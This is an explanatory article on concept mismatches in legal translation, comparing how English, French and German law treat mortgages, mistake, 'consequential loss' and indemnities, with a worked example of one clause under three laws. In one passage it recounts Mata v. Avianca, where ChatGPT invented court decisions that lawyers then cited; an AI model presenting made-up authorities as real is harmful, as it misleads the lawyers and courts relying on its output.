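# How AI systems confuse legal concepts from different jurisdictions

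## Legal concepts, legal systems and degrees of equivalence

A concept mismatch occurs when someone treats two legal concepts as the same although they differ in their conditions, scope or consequences. It arises mostly in translation and when a person trained in one country's law reads a document governed by another's. Even when every word in the document has a correct dictionary equivalent, the reader may reach the wrong legal result. Many people now use AI systems to translate contracts and answer questions about foreign law, and these systems can introduce such an error or repeat an existing one.

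A loan agreement gives a simple case. The parties wrote it in English, under the law of a jurisdiction that keeps the classical common law *mortgage*, and the borrower has granted the lender a mortgage over a factory and the finished goods that are waiting there for sale. A translator puts *hypothèque*, the usual French equivalent, and a French lawyer reads the translation. Both terms denote security for the payment of a debt, but Sarcevic, in *Terminological Incongruency in Legal Dictionaries for Translation*, found little else in common. A hypothèque applies only to immovables (chiefly land and buildings), and the debtor remains the owner. A mortgage "in its strict sense" can also cover movables, and it transfers legal title to the creditor until the debtor has paid. The French lawyer, applying the rules she knows, will conclude that the finished goods are no part of the security and that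 the borrower still owns the factory. She is wrong on both points. Most bilingual dictionaries of the time, Sarcevic noted, had no warning about even the difference in scope. (Her account dates from 1988, and lenders in England do not take title to land in this way today.)

### Common law and civil law systems

A common law system descends from English law, and court decisions are a main source of its law. A civil law system, as in France and Germany, rests mainly on codes. The difference affects where a lawyer has to look to find out what a concept means. In common law systems, according to Sarcevic, it is mainly judges who define terms, widening or narrowing them from case to case. In continental Europe, the opinions of legal scholars also carry weight and can lead to a new definition once a court accepts them. Statutory definitions are few, and courts can usually extend the ones that exist.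 A lawyer therefore cannot rely on a single provision, let alone a dictionary entry, for the meaning of a legal term.

Neither "common law" nor "civil law" names a jurisdiction, which is a territory with its own law and courts, such as Germany, California, or England and Wales. Comparative lawyers use these labels for legal families. *The point of view of a comparative lawyer* (de Groot, 1987) describes these families as groups of systems with much in common in their structure and their social, political and historical background. Systems in the same family can become less alike. Dutch private law was once very close to French law, but when de Groot wrote, it had been moving away for some 150 years, increasingly toward the German example. One country can also contain systems from different families, as Canada does, where Quebec has a civil law tradition and the rest of the country has common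 law. Two systems may also be closely related in one area of law and have no affinity in another. A statement about what holds "at common law" or "in civil law countries" is therefore at best a first guess about any particular jurisdiction.

### The language of a document and its governing law

The governing law of a contract determines what the contract means and what effects it has, whatever language it is written in. An Italian supplier and a Korean buyer may well write their contract in English and choose Swiss law. The English words then have the effects that Swiss law attaches to them. Decisions by English courts on the same words are at most evidence of what the parties had in mind.

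One language can also serve several legal systems. German is a language of the law in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each with its own civil code, and in South Tyrol, a province where German is an official language but the law is Italian. The word *Besitz* (possession) names different concepts in Germany and Austria. Under section 854 of the German Civil Code, a person acquires Besitz by gaining actual control over a thing, so a tenant has Besitz of the flat. Section 309 of the Austrian code also requires the will to keep the thing as one's own. A tenant doesn't have that will, so in Austria the tenant is only the *Inhaber* (holder) of the flat.

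De Groot found a similar problem in Dutch. In 1987, the *arrondissementsrechtbank* in the Netherlands was a court of first instance. In Belgium, the same name referred to a body made up of the presidents of three other courts, which decided which of those courts should hear a case. A Dutch lawyer reading a Belgian judgment therefore needed its legal terms translated, even though both legal systems used Dutch.

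*The Dubious Quality of Legal Dictionaries* (De Groot and van Laer, 2006) states the general rule that a language has as many legal languages as there are legal systems using it. A translator therefore translates from the terminology of one legal system into that of another, and has to choose the target system with the likely readers in mind. The translator may not switch between the terms of two target systems in one text, but may borrow a term from a third system if it is marked as borrowed. For instance, the Spanish *hipoteca* could become *hypothec*, a word from the English legal vocabulary of Quebec, but most English readers would need an explanation.

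According to de Groot, the difficulty of a legal translation depends first on how closely related the two legal systems are and only second on the languages. German texts on private law can be translated into Japanese without insurmountable problems because Japan adopted much of German private law. Translating from German into Dutch is riskier than it looks because the languages are similar but the legal systems differ in many details, and translators are misled by words that look alike but mean different things. De Groot, a comparative lawyer, argues from examples rather than measurements, but the argument gives a reason not to assume that a fluent translation is legally accurate.

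### Full, partial and zero equivalence

Sarcevic treats a concept as a set of characteristics and asks how far two sets overlap. Two concepts are fully equivalent when their characteristics coincide. De Groot and van Laer hold that this happens only where both terms belong to the same legal system, as in Belgium, Finland, Switzerland and to some degree Canada, where the same law exists in more than one language. Concepts from different systems come close to full equivalence when states have unified part of their law, or when one state has adopted a concept from another without changing how it works. Turkey adopted much private law from Switzerland in this way, and Indonesia from the Netherlands.

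Partial equivalence is the normal case between legal systems, and the contract terms that cause most trouble, such as consequential loss and indemnity, belong here. Two concepts overlap but lead to different results in some cases. Sarcevic distinguishes two forms:

- **Intersection:** each concept has characteristics that the other lacks.
- **Inclusion:** one concept has all the characteristics of the other and at least one more.

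When one concept includes the other, the direction of translation matters. If scope were the only difference, a translator could always render *hypothèque* as *mortgage*, because a mortgage can cover everything a hypothèque covers. The reverse would be safe only in a text about land. The two also differ in the transfer of title, and Sarcevic recommends adding a word to mark this. One French-English dictionary proposed *hypothèque translative*, "a hypothèque that transfers", which at least shows French readers that this is not the institution they know. Sarcevic speaks of near equivalence where the overlap is large or the extra characteristics are insignificant. In her view, a legal dictionary is reliable for translation only if its pairs reach that level, and pairs from different legal systems rarely do.

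Comparing the definitions of two legal terms is not enough to establish how far the concepts overlap. In 1988 the English *bankruptcy* and the German *Konkurs* had the same general definition, a proceeding to distribute an insolvent person's property among the creditors. But the English term, in its wide sense, covered at least six types of proceeding, including compulsory winding-up and administration, while German law had only two.

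Zero equivalence means that the target system has no counterpart, or only one so different that a translator should reject it. De Groot and van Laer list three options for the translator: keep the foreign term, paraphrase it, or introduce a term that the target system does not use. They warn that a text full of untranslated terms defeats the purpose of translating. A new term must give a lawyer some idea of the content and must not already mean something else in the target system. Their example of a good choice is "right in rem", a phrase from Roman law. The English version of a European Union regulation uses it for the French *droit réel* and the German *dingliches Recht*, a right in a thing that holds against everyone.

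Whether one term is an acceptable translation of another also depends on the translation's purpose. A reader who wants a rough idea of a foreign text, such as a manager reading a summary of a contract, can accept differences that would be serious in a translation with legal force of its own, such as a translation of the contract itself. De Groot and van Laer insist that the target terms in a translation with legal force be neither narrower nor broader than the source terms.

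### Functional equivalents and their critics

To find candidate terms, legal translators have borrowed a method from comparative law. They look for a functional equivalent, the rule or institution that does the same job in one legal system as a given concept does in another. Sarcevic illustrates the method by contrasting a linguist, who asks for the English equivalent of *hypothèque*, with a lawyer, who asks how a creditor obtains security for a debt at common law. The lawyer then checks what legal effects the answer has and which branch of law it belongs to.

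The functional method owes its standing largely to Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, the German scholars who wrote the best-known textbook on comparative law. *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) quotes Zweigert's claim of 1971: "The basic methodological principle of all comparative law is that of functionality." Its premise is that societies face similar problems and that their laws respond to them. Rules are then comparable if they solve the same problem, however different their wording or their place in the code. Zweigert added a presumption of similarity, under which a researcher who finds no equivalent abroad should first suspect that the question was too narrow or still contained concepts from the researcher's own law.

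A shared function is not enough for a good translation, however. De Groot and van Laer note that a German court would resolve some cases under *Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage* (collapse of the basis of the contract) that a French court would resolve under *erreur* (mistake). They still conclude that a translator should never use one term for the other, because the concepts' places in their legal systems are too different. Holl (2025), in *Legal Translation in the Realm of Comparative Law Research*, classes de Groot as a strong advocate of functionalism. That fits de Groot's preference for equivalents from the target system, but he clearly requires more than a shared function. Holl also notes that in translation studies, "functionalism" refers to the purpose of the translation, not the purpose of the legal rule.

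The French comparatist Pierre Legrand raises a more radical objection. In *Comparative Legal Studies and the Matter of Authenticity*, he argues that one can find the same problem with the same solution in two countries only by pretending that the problem and solution arose "in a vacuum". Law belongs to a culture in the way literature does. What counts as a problem or a solution depends on how a legal community thinks, so on this view the researcher creates the sameness by leaving out the differences. *The Negative Turn in Comparative Law* (Legrand, 2025) is still as uncompromising, rejecting the use of any method in the field and dealing with functionalism mostly in a footnote.

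Michaels replies that critics have misread functional equivalence, which means that two institutions resemble each other in only one respect. Tort law, which makes wrongdoers pay damages, and accident insurance both compensate victims, but they differ in structure and in their other effects, such as deterrence. Functionalists do not have to ignore culture either. They look at it from outside, and they separate law from society only as an aid to analysis. Michaels concedes that the similarity a researcher finds depends on which function the researcher chose to examine, and that nothing proves compensation is the "real" function of tort law. Michaels concludes that the method is strong for understanding and comparing laws and weak for evaluating or unifying them.

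This reply seems to answer the charge that functionalists erase differences, but it also limits what they can offer a translator. A functional equivalent is only a candidate, and the translator must still check its other effects. Even after that check, Legrand's objection partly holds. German courts derived the doctrine on the collapse of the basis of a contract from *Treu und Glauben* (good faith), and no short description conveys how German lawyers argue about good faith, although a practitioner who has to decide quickly whether a clause is safe will need one.

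### Five features of a legal concept

Most translation work doesn't allow for full comparative research, and Kusik (2025), in *The Application of Comparative Law Methods in the Legal Translation Process*, finds it hard to imagine a translator doing it for every difficult term. Sarcevic's own comparison of *mortgage* and *hypothèque* used only function, scope and legal effect. For contracts and regulation, it helps to use a slightly finer division into five features. The table applies these to the French and German concepts in de Groot and van Laer's example, using the current text of the two civil codes.

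| Feature | *Erreur* (France) | *Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage* (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** the event that brings the rule into play | A party was mistaken when it agreed to the contract | Circumstances on which the contract rests change seriously afterwards, or an assumption on which it rests proves false |
| **Conditions:** what else must be true | The mistake was excusable and concerned an essential quality of the performance or of the other party; without it, that party would have refused or wanted substantially different terms | The parties would have agreed on other terms or none, and it would be unreasonable to hold one of them to the unchanged contract |
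| **Scope:** what the rule covers and leaves out | Defects in consent; a mistake about value alone generally does not count | The later fate of a contract as well as false assumptions at its start; not risks that the contract or a statute places on one party |
| **Consequences:** what follows | Annulment | Adaptation of the contract; withdrawal or termination if adaptation is impossible or unreasonable |
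| **Power to adjust:** whether a court can change the result | No power to rewrite the terms under this rule | Power to order changed terms |

*Erreur* and the German rule overlap when both parties to a sale relied on a fact that turns out to be untrue. Either rule might then apply, depending on the governing law. Under French law the buyer could ask a court to annul the sale, while under German law the buyer would ordinarily ask first for different terms, perhaps a lower price. A change in the law can also create a closer equivalent. Since 2016, article 1195 of the French Civil Code has allowed a judge to revise a contract after an unforeseeable change of circumstances, and in such cases it is a closer match to the German rule than *erreur* is.

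The last feature is the easiest to miss because it does not appear in the contract's text. A clause can look absolute even when the governing law allows a judge to reduce or replace it.

### Four kinds of error

A concept mismatch is only one kind of wrong statement about foreign law. The term is one that competent translators use, and the rule is real and in force in its own system, but the statement attributes one or more of the five features to a foreign concept that lacks them. The French lawyer with the loan agreement made this mistake about scope and consequences.

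A plain mistranslation uses a term for an entirely different concept. De Groot and van Laer give the example of translating "common law" into French as *droit commun*. They reject this because the French term already means something very different, namely the ordinary law that applies where no special rule does. Comparing the five features is unnecessary here because the two terms do not share a function.

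An invented authority is a statute or court decision that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. A search for those decisions would have failed to find them. Looking up the sources may not reveal a concept mismatch, because they may all be genuine.

An outdated rule was once the law but no longer is. Until 1992, a lender in the Netherlands could hold ownership of goods as security for a loan, an arrangement called *fiduciaire eigendom*. De Groot and van Laer report that the concept then ceased to be part of Dutch law. They recommend the old name as a Dutch translation of the German *Sicherungseigentum*, a form of security ownership that Germany still has. Dutch lawyers remember what the term meant, and it no longer refers to anything in their own law. Using it in advice to a Dutch bank would therefore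 be an error, even though it is a sound translation in a text about German law.

### Language models, retrieval and benchmarks

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Dedicated machine translation systems only translate, whereas a language model can translate a clause, explain it and give an opinion on it in the same conversation. According to *Applying Large Language Models in Legal Translation* (Bajčić and Golenko, 2024), such models can also take on a new task after seeing one or a few examples. In retrieval, software fetches documents, such as statutes or earlier contracts, and gives them to the model before it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for marking the answers. Its scores are evidence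 only about the languages, jurisdictions and kinds of error that its questions cover.

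## Consequential loss under English, French and German law

Suppliers often accept liability for breaking a contract but exclude "consequential loss". The phrase comes from common law practice, yet companies use it in contracts under almost any law. The law firm CMS (2025) looked at energy contracts in more than 40 jurisdictions and found the exclusion in almost every one, although few of them give the term a clear meaning. CMS thinks the phrase probably spread through international model contracts, whose drafters often had English or New York law in mind. English, French and German law all have rules about which losses a party must pay for after a breach, but they divide those losses differently. Because the categories are only partly equivalent, most of the money in a dispute can depend on which law applies.

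### The two limbs of *Hadley v Baxendale*

The English meaning goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, which the Court of Exchequer decided in 1854. The crank shaft of a steam mill in Gloucester had broken, and the millers paid the carriers Pickford & Co. to take it to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carriers' delay kept the mill idle for several more days, and the millers claimed their lost profit.

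A jury found for the millers, but the court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury no rule for assessing the damages. Baron Alderson supplied one, and lawyers now speak of its two limbs. The party in breach must pay for:

- **First limb:** loss that arises naturally from the breach, "according to the usual course of things".
- **Second limb:** loss that both parties can reasonably be supposed to have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach.

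The second limb matters when the claimant's situation is unusual and the other party knew about it. Alderson reasoned that a party who knows of an unusual risk can negotiate special terms about damages, and that it would be unjust to take this chance away. The millers failed on both limbs. A miller who sends off a broken shaft may well have a spare, so a stoppage is not the usual result of a delay, and the court found that nobody had told the carriers that this mill depended on the delivery. (According to the printed report, the millers' servant did tell the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped. The judgment takes no account of it.)

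The claimant can recover loss under either limb. Any other loss is too remote, so the party in breach does not have to pay for it, even without an exclusion clause. Alderson used neither "direct loss" nor "consequential loss". According to CMS, in England today "direct loss" means loss under the first limb, while "indirect loss" and "consequential loss" both mean loss under the second.

Lost profit can fall under either limb. In *Victoria Laundry v Newman Industries* (1949), a laundry received a boiler about five months late. The Court of Appeal let it recover the ordinary profit it would have made with the boiler, but not the exceptional profit from some dyeing contracts, because the seller had not known about them. If the seller had known, the laundry could have claimed that profit too, under the second limb.

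### The traditional English reading of an exclusion

In England, a clause that excludes "consequential loss" without defining it traditionally excludes only second-limb loss. The buyer can still claim any loss that flows naturally from the breach, including ordinary lost profit.

In *British Sugar Plc v NEI Power Projects Limited* (1997), NEI had supplied electrical equipment for about £106,585. British Sugar alleged that poor design and installation had caused breakdowns, and it claimed more than £5 million, mostly for higher production costs and lost profits. The contract capped NEI's liability for consequential loss at the value of the contract. NEI argued that any reasonable business person would call lost profit consequential. It relied on *McGregor on Damages*, a leading textbook, which distinguishes normal loss, which every claimant in a similar position would suffer, from consequential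 loss, which is particular to the claimant. The textbook classes lost profits as consequential.

The Court of Appeal rejected this and held that the cap applied only to loss that did not result directly and naturally from the breach. Lord Justice Waller said the court had already read "consequential" this way in similar clauses, in cases reported in 1935 and 1978. He reasoned that once a court has settled what a phrase means, business people who use it in a similar context presumably intend that meaning. NEI's reading would also have left very little for the opening words of the clause to cover, although they made the seller liable for "any loss". The ruling answered a preliminary question, so the court did not decide how much British Sugar had lost.

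Later courts applied the same reading to other defective equipment. In *Hotel Services v Hilton* (2000), the supplier of hotel minibars had excluded "indirect or consequential" loss. According to Building Law Monthly's *Indirect and Consequential Losses Again*, the Court of Appeal still allowed recovery of the cost of replacing the defective units and the profit lost on them. Mondaq's *Loss of ROCs held to be direct loss* explains that the chillers leaked ammonia and that the lost minibar profit was direct loss, whereas damage to the profitability of the hotel itself would have been consequential.

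### Challenges in England and Australia

Many people in business would expect a clause excluding consequential loss to cover lost profit, and some English judges have said so. CMS's *Indirect and consequential loss exclusions* collects the criticism. In *Scottish Power v BP* (2015), a Commercial Court judge called the traditional reading "unnatural". A year later, in *Transocean v Providence*, the Court of Appeal thought it "questionable whether some of those cases would be decided in the same way" now that courts pay more attention to context. That remark did not overrule the earlier cases, since the contract in *Transocean* had its own long definition of consequential loss.

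*Star Polaris v HHIC-Phil* (2016) went further. A ship's engine failed about eight months after delivery, and the shipyard relied on a clause that excluded "consequential or special losses". The same clause set out in detail what the yard would do about defects and replaced all its other obligations. The arbitrators, and then the Commercial Court, concluded that "consequential" here had "a cause and effect sense", as quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Star Polaris consequential loss in shipbuilding disputes*. The yard had to repair or replace defective parts and repair physical damage, and the buyer bore the financial losses that followed from the engine failure, whichever limb they belonged to.

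The traditional reading has still survived. In *2 Entertain v Sony* (2020), the High Court accepted that it should give the words their natural meaning in context and then equated consequential loss with the second limb. CMS suggests that the present law may be best described as a presumption that "consequential loss", if undefined, means second-limb loss unless the rest of the contract indicates otherwise. This seems right for a clause with no helpful context, though the Court of Appeal has yet to settle the matter.

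Courts in some other common law jurisdictions have abandoned the English reading, as Bell, Steensma and Hall note in an article on construction contracts. The best-known break came in Australia, where the Court of Appeal of Victoria adopted much the same distinction that NEI had urged on the English court. It held in *Environmental Systems v Peerless Holdings* (2008) that consequential loss was everything beyond the normal measure of damages, such as lost profits and extra expenses. Five years later, in *Regional Power v Pacific Hydro*, a judge in Western Australia read the words in the context of the particular contract rather than replace one fixed definition with another.

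### Lost profits after *EE v Virgin Mobile*

Many contracts expressly exclude liability for lost profits, often in the same clause as consequential loss. *EE v Virgin Mobile* concerned such an exclusion, and readers can easily overstate what it decided.

Virgin Mobile has no radio network of its own and had promised to use EE's network exclusively, except for customers who received 5G from another operator. EE alleged that Virgin Mobile had broken this promise by moving customers without 5G to other networks, and claimed the revenue it would otherwise have earned, about £24.6 million. The first-instance judgment, *EE Limited v Virgin Mobile Telecoms Limited* (2023), sets out the contract's exclusions in full. Clause 34.4 excluded "indirect or consequential or special or incidental loss". Clause 34.5 excluded liability for "anticipated profits", apart from certain claims by Virgin Mobile.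 Virgin Mobile relied on clause 34.5 and asked the High Court to dismiss the claim without a trial. The court did so, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two judges to one in February 2025.

EE had argued that "anticipated profits" meant profits from business outside the contract, so that it could still claim the charges Virgin Mobile would have paid under it. Lord Justice Zacaroli disagreed because clause 34.4 already covered loss that did not arise directly from performance, and clause 34.5 had to cover something more. According to Mayer Brown's *English Court of Appeal Rules on "loss of anticipated profits" Exclusion Clause* (2025), the majority also noted that EE could still have sought an injunction or claimed money it had spent in vain. Lord Justice Phillips, dissenting, found it surprising that Virgin Mobile could divert customers in breach of a central promise and owe nothing for the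 lost revenue. Lord Justice Coulson had the deciding vote, which he cast reluctantly according to Nail's *Choose your words carefully*.

The decision establishes that an exclusion of "anticipated profits" can cover the profit a party expected from the contract itself. It does not give "loss of profits" a fixed meaning. Slaughter and May's *Excluding anticipated profits and savings* says the phrase is not a term of art, and Lord Justice Coulson called the earlier cases a "ragbag" of particular results. The court did not reconsider what "consequential loss" means, because Virgin Mobile won on clause 34.5. Whether Virgin Mobile had broken the contract also remained undecided.

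A clause that excludes only "consequential loss" is therefore no wider after *EE* than before, but one that names lost profits can be very wide. In *Trinsic Collagen v Procoll* (2026), the High Court upheld an express exclusion that barred a drinks company's claim for more than £7 million in lost profits over defective collagen. Bristows' *The bespoke bargain bites back* reports that the buyer had contested the exclusion during negotiations and obtained better prices and other concessions in return.

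### French law: foreseeable loss and direct loss

French law has no concept of consequential loss. The Civil Code deals with contract damages in three short articles, which CMS sets out in its guide to the subject:

- **Article 1231-2:** damages cover the loss that the creditor has suffered and the gain that it has missed.
- **Article 1231-3:** the debtor pays only for damage that the parties foresaw or could have foreseen when they made the contract, unless the breach was due to gross or wilful fault.
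- **Article 1231-4:** even in cases of gross or wilful fault, damages cover only the immediate and direct consequences of the breach.

Lost profit is therefore an ordinary part of French damages. It has to pass two separate tests, foreseeability and directness. French textbooks illustrate foreseeability with a carrier who loses a parcel that turns out to contain jewels. The carrier could foresee the loss of a parcel, but not the loss of jewels. Directness is about causation, and courts decide case by case how far down the chain of events a loss is still direct.

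The foreseeability test should look familiar to an English lawyer. During the argument in *Hadley v Baxendale*, Baron Parke, one of the judges, called the corresponding rule in the French code sensible. French scholars also distinguish intrinsic damage, which affects the very thing the debtor promised, from extrinsic damage, which affects the creditor's other interests. Extrinsic damage counts as foreseeable if the debtor knew, or should have known, of the circumstances that made it likely. Extrinsic damage of this kind seems to be the nearest French counterpart to second-limb loss, but contracts do not normally use the term.

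Contracts do use the word *indirect*, but it has almost opposite effects in English and French law. In England, a buyer can recover indirect loss unless the contract excludes it. In France, article 1231-4 bars a creditor from recovering *dommage indirect* for breach of contract, so a clause that excludes it, read literally, has no effect.

French energy contracts often contain the English phrase anyway. Article 1188 requires the court to look for the parties' common intention rather than stop at the literal meaning of the words. CMS expects courts to find that intention in the minutes of the negotiations, particularly where the parties exchanged successive drafts by email. If the court can't establish a common intention, it gives the clause the meaning that a reasonable person in the same situation would give it. Under article 1191, a meaning that gives a clause some effect prevails over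 one that gives it none, which counts against treating "consequential loss" as mere *dommage indirect*.

Commentators have proposed two main meanings for "consequential loss". One is "second degree" damage, which follows necessarily from a first, immediate damage and is still direct in the legal sense. The other is economic loss, such as lost profit, however direct the causal link. CMS considers the economic meaning the usual one in industrial contracts. Some statutes and writers also use the term, or French versions of it, as a synonym for indirect damage. The French version of a widely used construction contract from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, uses the phrase *la perte ou le dommage indirect ou conséquent*. CMS remarks that this wording is of little help because it does not distinguish indirect from consequential loss.

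The English term would be hard to translate even into a legal system with tidier categories. *Why It Is Ill-Advised to Translate Consequential Damage by Dommage Indirect*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, finds at least five meanings of "consequential damage":

- the loss of what a party expected to gain from the contract
- money a party spent in reliance on the contract
- damage that the breach caused only indirectly
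- loss under the second limb of *Hadley*
- abnormal damage

The French term has three meanings of its own: indirectly caused damage, damage that is too remote, and damage to someone other than the direct victim. The article recommends *dommage consécutif* because it considers the phrase free of legal connotations in French, but CMS reports that French writers on construction law sometimes use *dommages consécutifs* for damage to equipment that results from a defect in a building's structure.

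The same problem arises within Québec, in both English and French. Article 1607 of the Civil Code of Québec allows damages only for injury that is "an immediate and direct consequence" of the debtor's default, and the French text has equal authority. Suppose a company takes an exclusion of "indirect damages" from an Ontario contract, translates it as *dommages indirects* and chooses Québec law. Read literally, the clause in either language excludes only damages that article 1607 already denies. This results solely from the change of governing law, since the translation is linguistically accurate.

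### German law: full compensation and control of standard terms

The German Civil Code (BGB) does not use the terms consequential, direct or indirect loss either. Section 249 requires the liable party to put the other party in the position it would be in if the harmful event had not happened. The main limit is adequate causation, which excludes consequences that only a highly improbable course of events could cause. According to CMS's *Law and regulation of consequential damages clauses in the energy sector*, German law has no concept similar to *Hadley v Baxendale*.

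Section 252 confirms that damages include lost profit. Its second sentence counts profit as lost if it was probable in the ordinary course of events or in the special circumstances. A reader trained in English law could mistake this for the two limbs of *Hadley*, but its purpose is to make lost profit easier to prove, and the party in breach need not have known of the special circumstances. Notice matters under section 254, which lets a court reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant failed to warn the other party of a danger of unusually high loss that the other party neither knew nor should have known about. On the facts of *Hadley*, a German court today could divide the loss between the millers and the carriers.

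Under section 276(3), a party cannot exclude its liability for intentional breach in advance, even in a negotiated contract. The rules on standard terms, which one party prepares for use in many contracts and presents to the other, are much stricter. German courts apply these rules even between businesses, and they generally refuse to let a company use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence or for the breach of essential duties. If an exclusion in standard terms is too broad and favours the party that proposed it, the whole exclusion is void and the ordinary rules on damages apply. If a standard term is valid but ambiguous, section 305c(2) resolves the doubt against the party that introduced it.

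*Vertragsenglisch für Management und Berater* (Pischel, 2013), a German handbook on English contract language, includes a typical American clause, written in capitals, that excludes consequential damages, lost profits and other types of loss. The clause is invalid in Germany as a standard term. If the parties had negotiated it individually, Pischel says, a court would reduce it to what the law permits.

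Even if an exclusion of "consequential loss" is valid, its meaning is unsettled. In 1991 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, inferred from the use of English terms in a contract under German law that the parties wanted those terms to have their specific English meaning. A higher regional court in Munich followed this ruling in 1993. On this approach, "consequential loss" would mean loss under the second limb of *Hadley*. Prominent scholars have criticised the assumption behind these rulings, and CMS knows of no later decision that applies or rejects it.

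If a court instead reads the clause in German terms, it will probably take it to mean *Folgeschäden* (consequential damage) or *mittelbare Schäden* (indirect damage), neither of which has an agreed definition. Lawyers generally accept that repair costs are direct loss. For other losses, courts look to the parties' intentions. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice described direct loss as the evident consequence of a breach in the usual course of things, and counted higher financing costs as direct. In 2011 it found that an exclusion of indirect loss did not cover statutory interest, but treated interest damages above the statutory rate as consequential. CMS warns against reading the 1994 decision as a German version of the first limb, because courts stress that they decide case by case.

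*Mangelfolgeschaden* (damage resulting from a defect) overlaps only in part with the English concept of consequential loss, although it looks like the most exact translation and Pischel gives it for "consequential damages". The German term comes from the law of defective goods, where it contrasts with *Mangelschaden*, the loss that lies in the defect itself, such as the cost of repair. If a faulty machine catches fire and burns the buyer's stock, the burnt stock is a *Mangelfolgeschaden*, but an English court might well call it direct loss, since a fire can destroy nearby goods in the ordinary course of things. Conversely, a buyer can suffer second-limb loss from late delivery of a machine that has no defect, and that loss is not a *Mangelfolgeschaden*. Pischel lists lost profit separately, as an example of "indirect damages" or *mittelbare Schäden*, although English lawyers normally treat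 "indirect" and "consequential" as the same thing.

### One defective machine under three laws

Suppose a manufacturer sells a factory a defective machine, which stands still for some weeks. The factory spends 100,000 euros on repairs and loses 400,000 euros of ordinary profit. It also loses 500,000 euros of profit on an exceptional contract, which the manufacturer knew about when it sold the machine. The sale contract contains one exclusion, in English: "The seller is not liable for consequential loss."

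The calculation rests on several assumptions. The buyer can prove all three amounts, they do not overlap, and the buyer could not have avoided them. The seller caused the defect through ordinary negligence, not gross negligence or intent. Without the exclusion, a court applying any of these laws would award the full 1,000,000 euros, so a French court would regard all three losses as direct and foreseeable. The parties have opted out of the United Nations convention on international sales, which would otherwise apply to many cross-border sales under French or German law. The exclusion is valid except where the table treats it as void.

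| Governing law and reading of "consequential loss" | Repairs (100,000) | Ordinary profit (400,000) | Exceptional contract (500,000) | Buyer recovers (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England: second-limb loss only | yes | yes | no | 500,000 |
| England: cause and effect, as in *Star Polaris* | yes | no | no | 100,000 |
| Australia: all loss beyond the normal measure, as in *Peerless* | yes | no | no | 100,000 |
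| France: indirect damage under article 1231-4 | yes | yes | yes | 1,000,000 |
| France: "second degree" damage | yes | no | no | 100,000 |
| France: economic loss | yes | no | no | 100,000 |
| France: both parties had the traditional English meaning in mind | yes | yes | no | 500,000 |
| Germany: void as one of the seller's standard terms | yes | yes | yes | 1,000,000 |
| Germany: negotiated clause, traditional English meaning | yes | yes | no | 500,000 |
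| Germany: negotiated clause, loss beyond the evident consequences | yes | yes | no | 500,000 |
| Germany: negotiated clause, all lost profit counts as indirect | yes | no | no | 100,000 |

In England, the buyer can expect 500,000 euros because nothing in or around the clause suggests the meaning that the court adopted in *Star Polaris*. If the clause also excluded "loss of profit", an English court could well, after *EE*, apply those words to both the ordinary and the exceptional profit and leave the buyer with 100,000 euros. It would still have to read the whole contract first.

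The outcome under French law is uncertain. In an industrial contract, 100,000 euros may be the most likely result, since CMS regards economic loss as the usual meaning of "consequential loss" in such contracts. If emails showed that both sides had discussed *Hadley v Baxendale*, 500,000 would be more likely. The clause may also be invalid. French courts presume that a professional seller knew of a hidden defect, and they let that seller rely on an exclusion only against a buyer in the same specialised trade. Any other buyer could claim the full million for a hidden defect, whatever "consequential loss" means.

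In Germany, the clause is very probably void if it is one of the seller's standard terms, because it makes no exception for gross negligence or essential duties. The buyer then recovers everything. If the parties really negotiated the clause, no German authority settles whether the buyer receives 100,000 or 500,000 euros.

### What an AI reviewer would infer from a literal translation

In *Loss for Words*, Soper (2024) asked ChatGPT about the English term "consequential loss", compared its answers with the case law and advised readers not to follow them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this early trial is weak evidence about current ones. But even a model that is accurate on English, French and German law can go wrong if it starts from a translated clause and applies the law that the translation suggests.

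If English law governs the machine contract and the traditional reading applies, the buyer can still claim 500,000 euros. A company might ask an AI reviewer for this figure but give it only a French or German translation. The errors below are inferred from the meanings of the terms, not observed in a test of any model.

- ***Dommage indirect*:** The reviewer applies article 1231-4, concludes that the clause excludes only what the buyer could never have claimed, and reports 1,000,000 euros. It overlooks the exclusion of the exceptional contract.
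- ***Dommage consécutif*:** The reviewer takes the phrase to mean any damage that follows from the breakdown. It reports 100,000 euros and writes off 400,000 in ordinary profit that the buyer can recover.
- ***Mangelfolgeschaden*:** The reviewer looks for damage to the buyer's other property, finds none and reports 1,000,000 euros.
- ***Mittelbarer Schaden*:** The reviewer treats lost profit as the standard example of indirect damage and reports 100,000 euros.

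When French or German law governs the contract, the risk remains even if the phrase is left in English. The reviewer may recognise "consequential loss", apply *Hadley v Baxendale* and report, with a correct citation, that the buyer can recover 500,000 euros. If German law governs and the clause is one of the seller's standard terms, a buyer who relies on that answer gives up a good claim to the other 500,000.

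## Indemnities and agreed damages across legal systems

Many contracts that exclude some losses also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to bear another party's specified loss or liability. A supplier of vehicle parts, for example, may promise to indemnify the buyer against patent claims. The word is common in English-language contracts, but NEC4, a British family of standard construction contracts, stopped using it, partly because people outside the UK do not understand it well, according to Fenwick Elliott's *I is for Indemnity*. Depending on the governing law and the wording, "indemnify" can mean paying for a loss after it happens, preventing the loss, or taking charge of the other party's defence.

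### Trigger, fault and covered loss in English law

An English indemnity need not depend on a breach of contract. Fenwick Elliott gives the example of a contractor who indemnifies an employer against injuries caused by building works. If somebody is hurt, the contractor has to pay, even if it has kept every promise in the contract. English law has few fixed rules on indemnities. Osborne Clarke's *Spotlight on contractual indemnities* (2019) even says that there is no settled "law of indemnities", so an indemnity's effect depends almost entirely on its wording.

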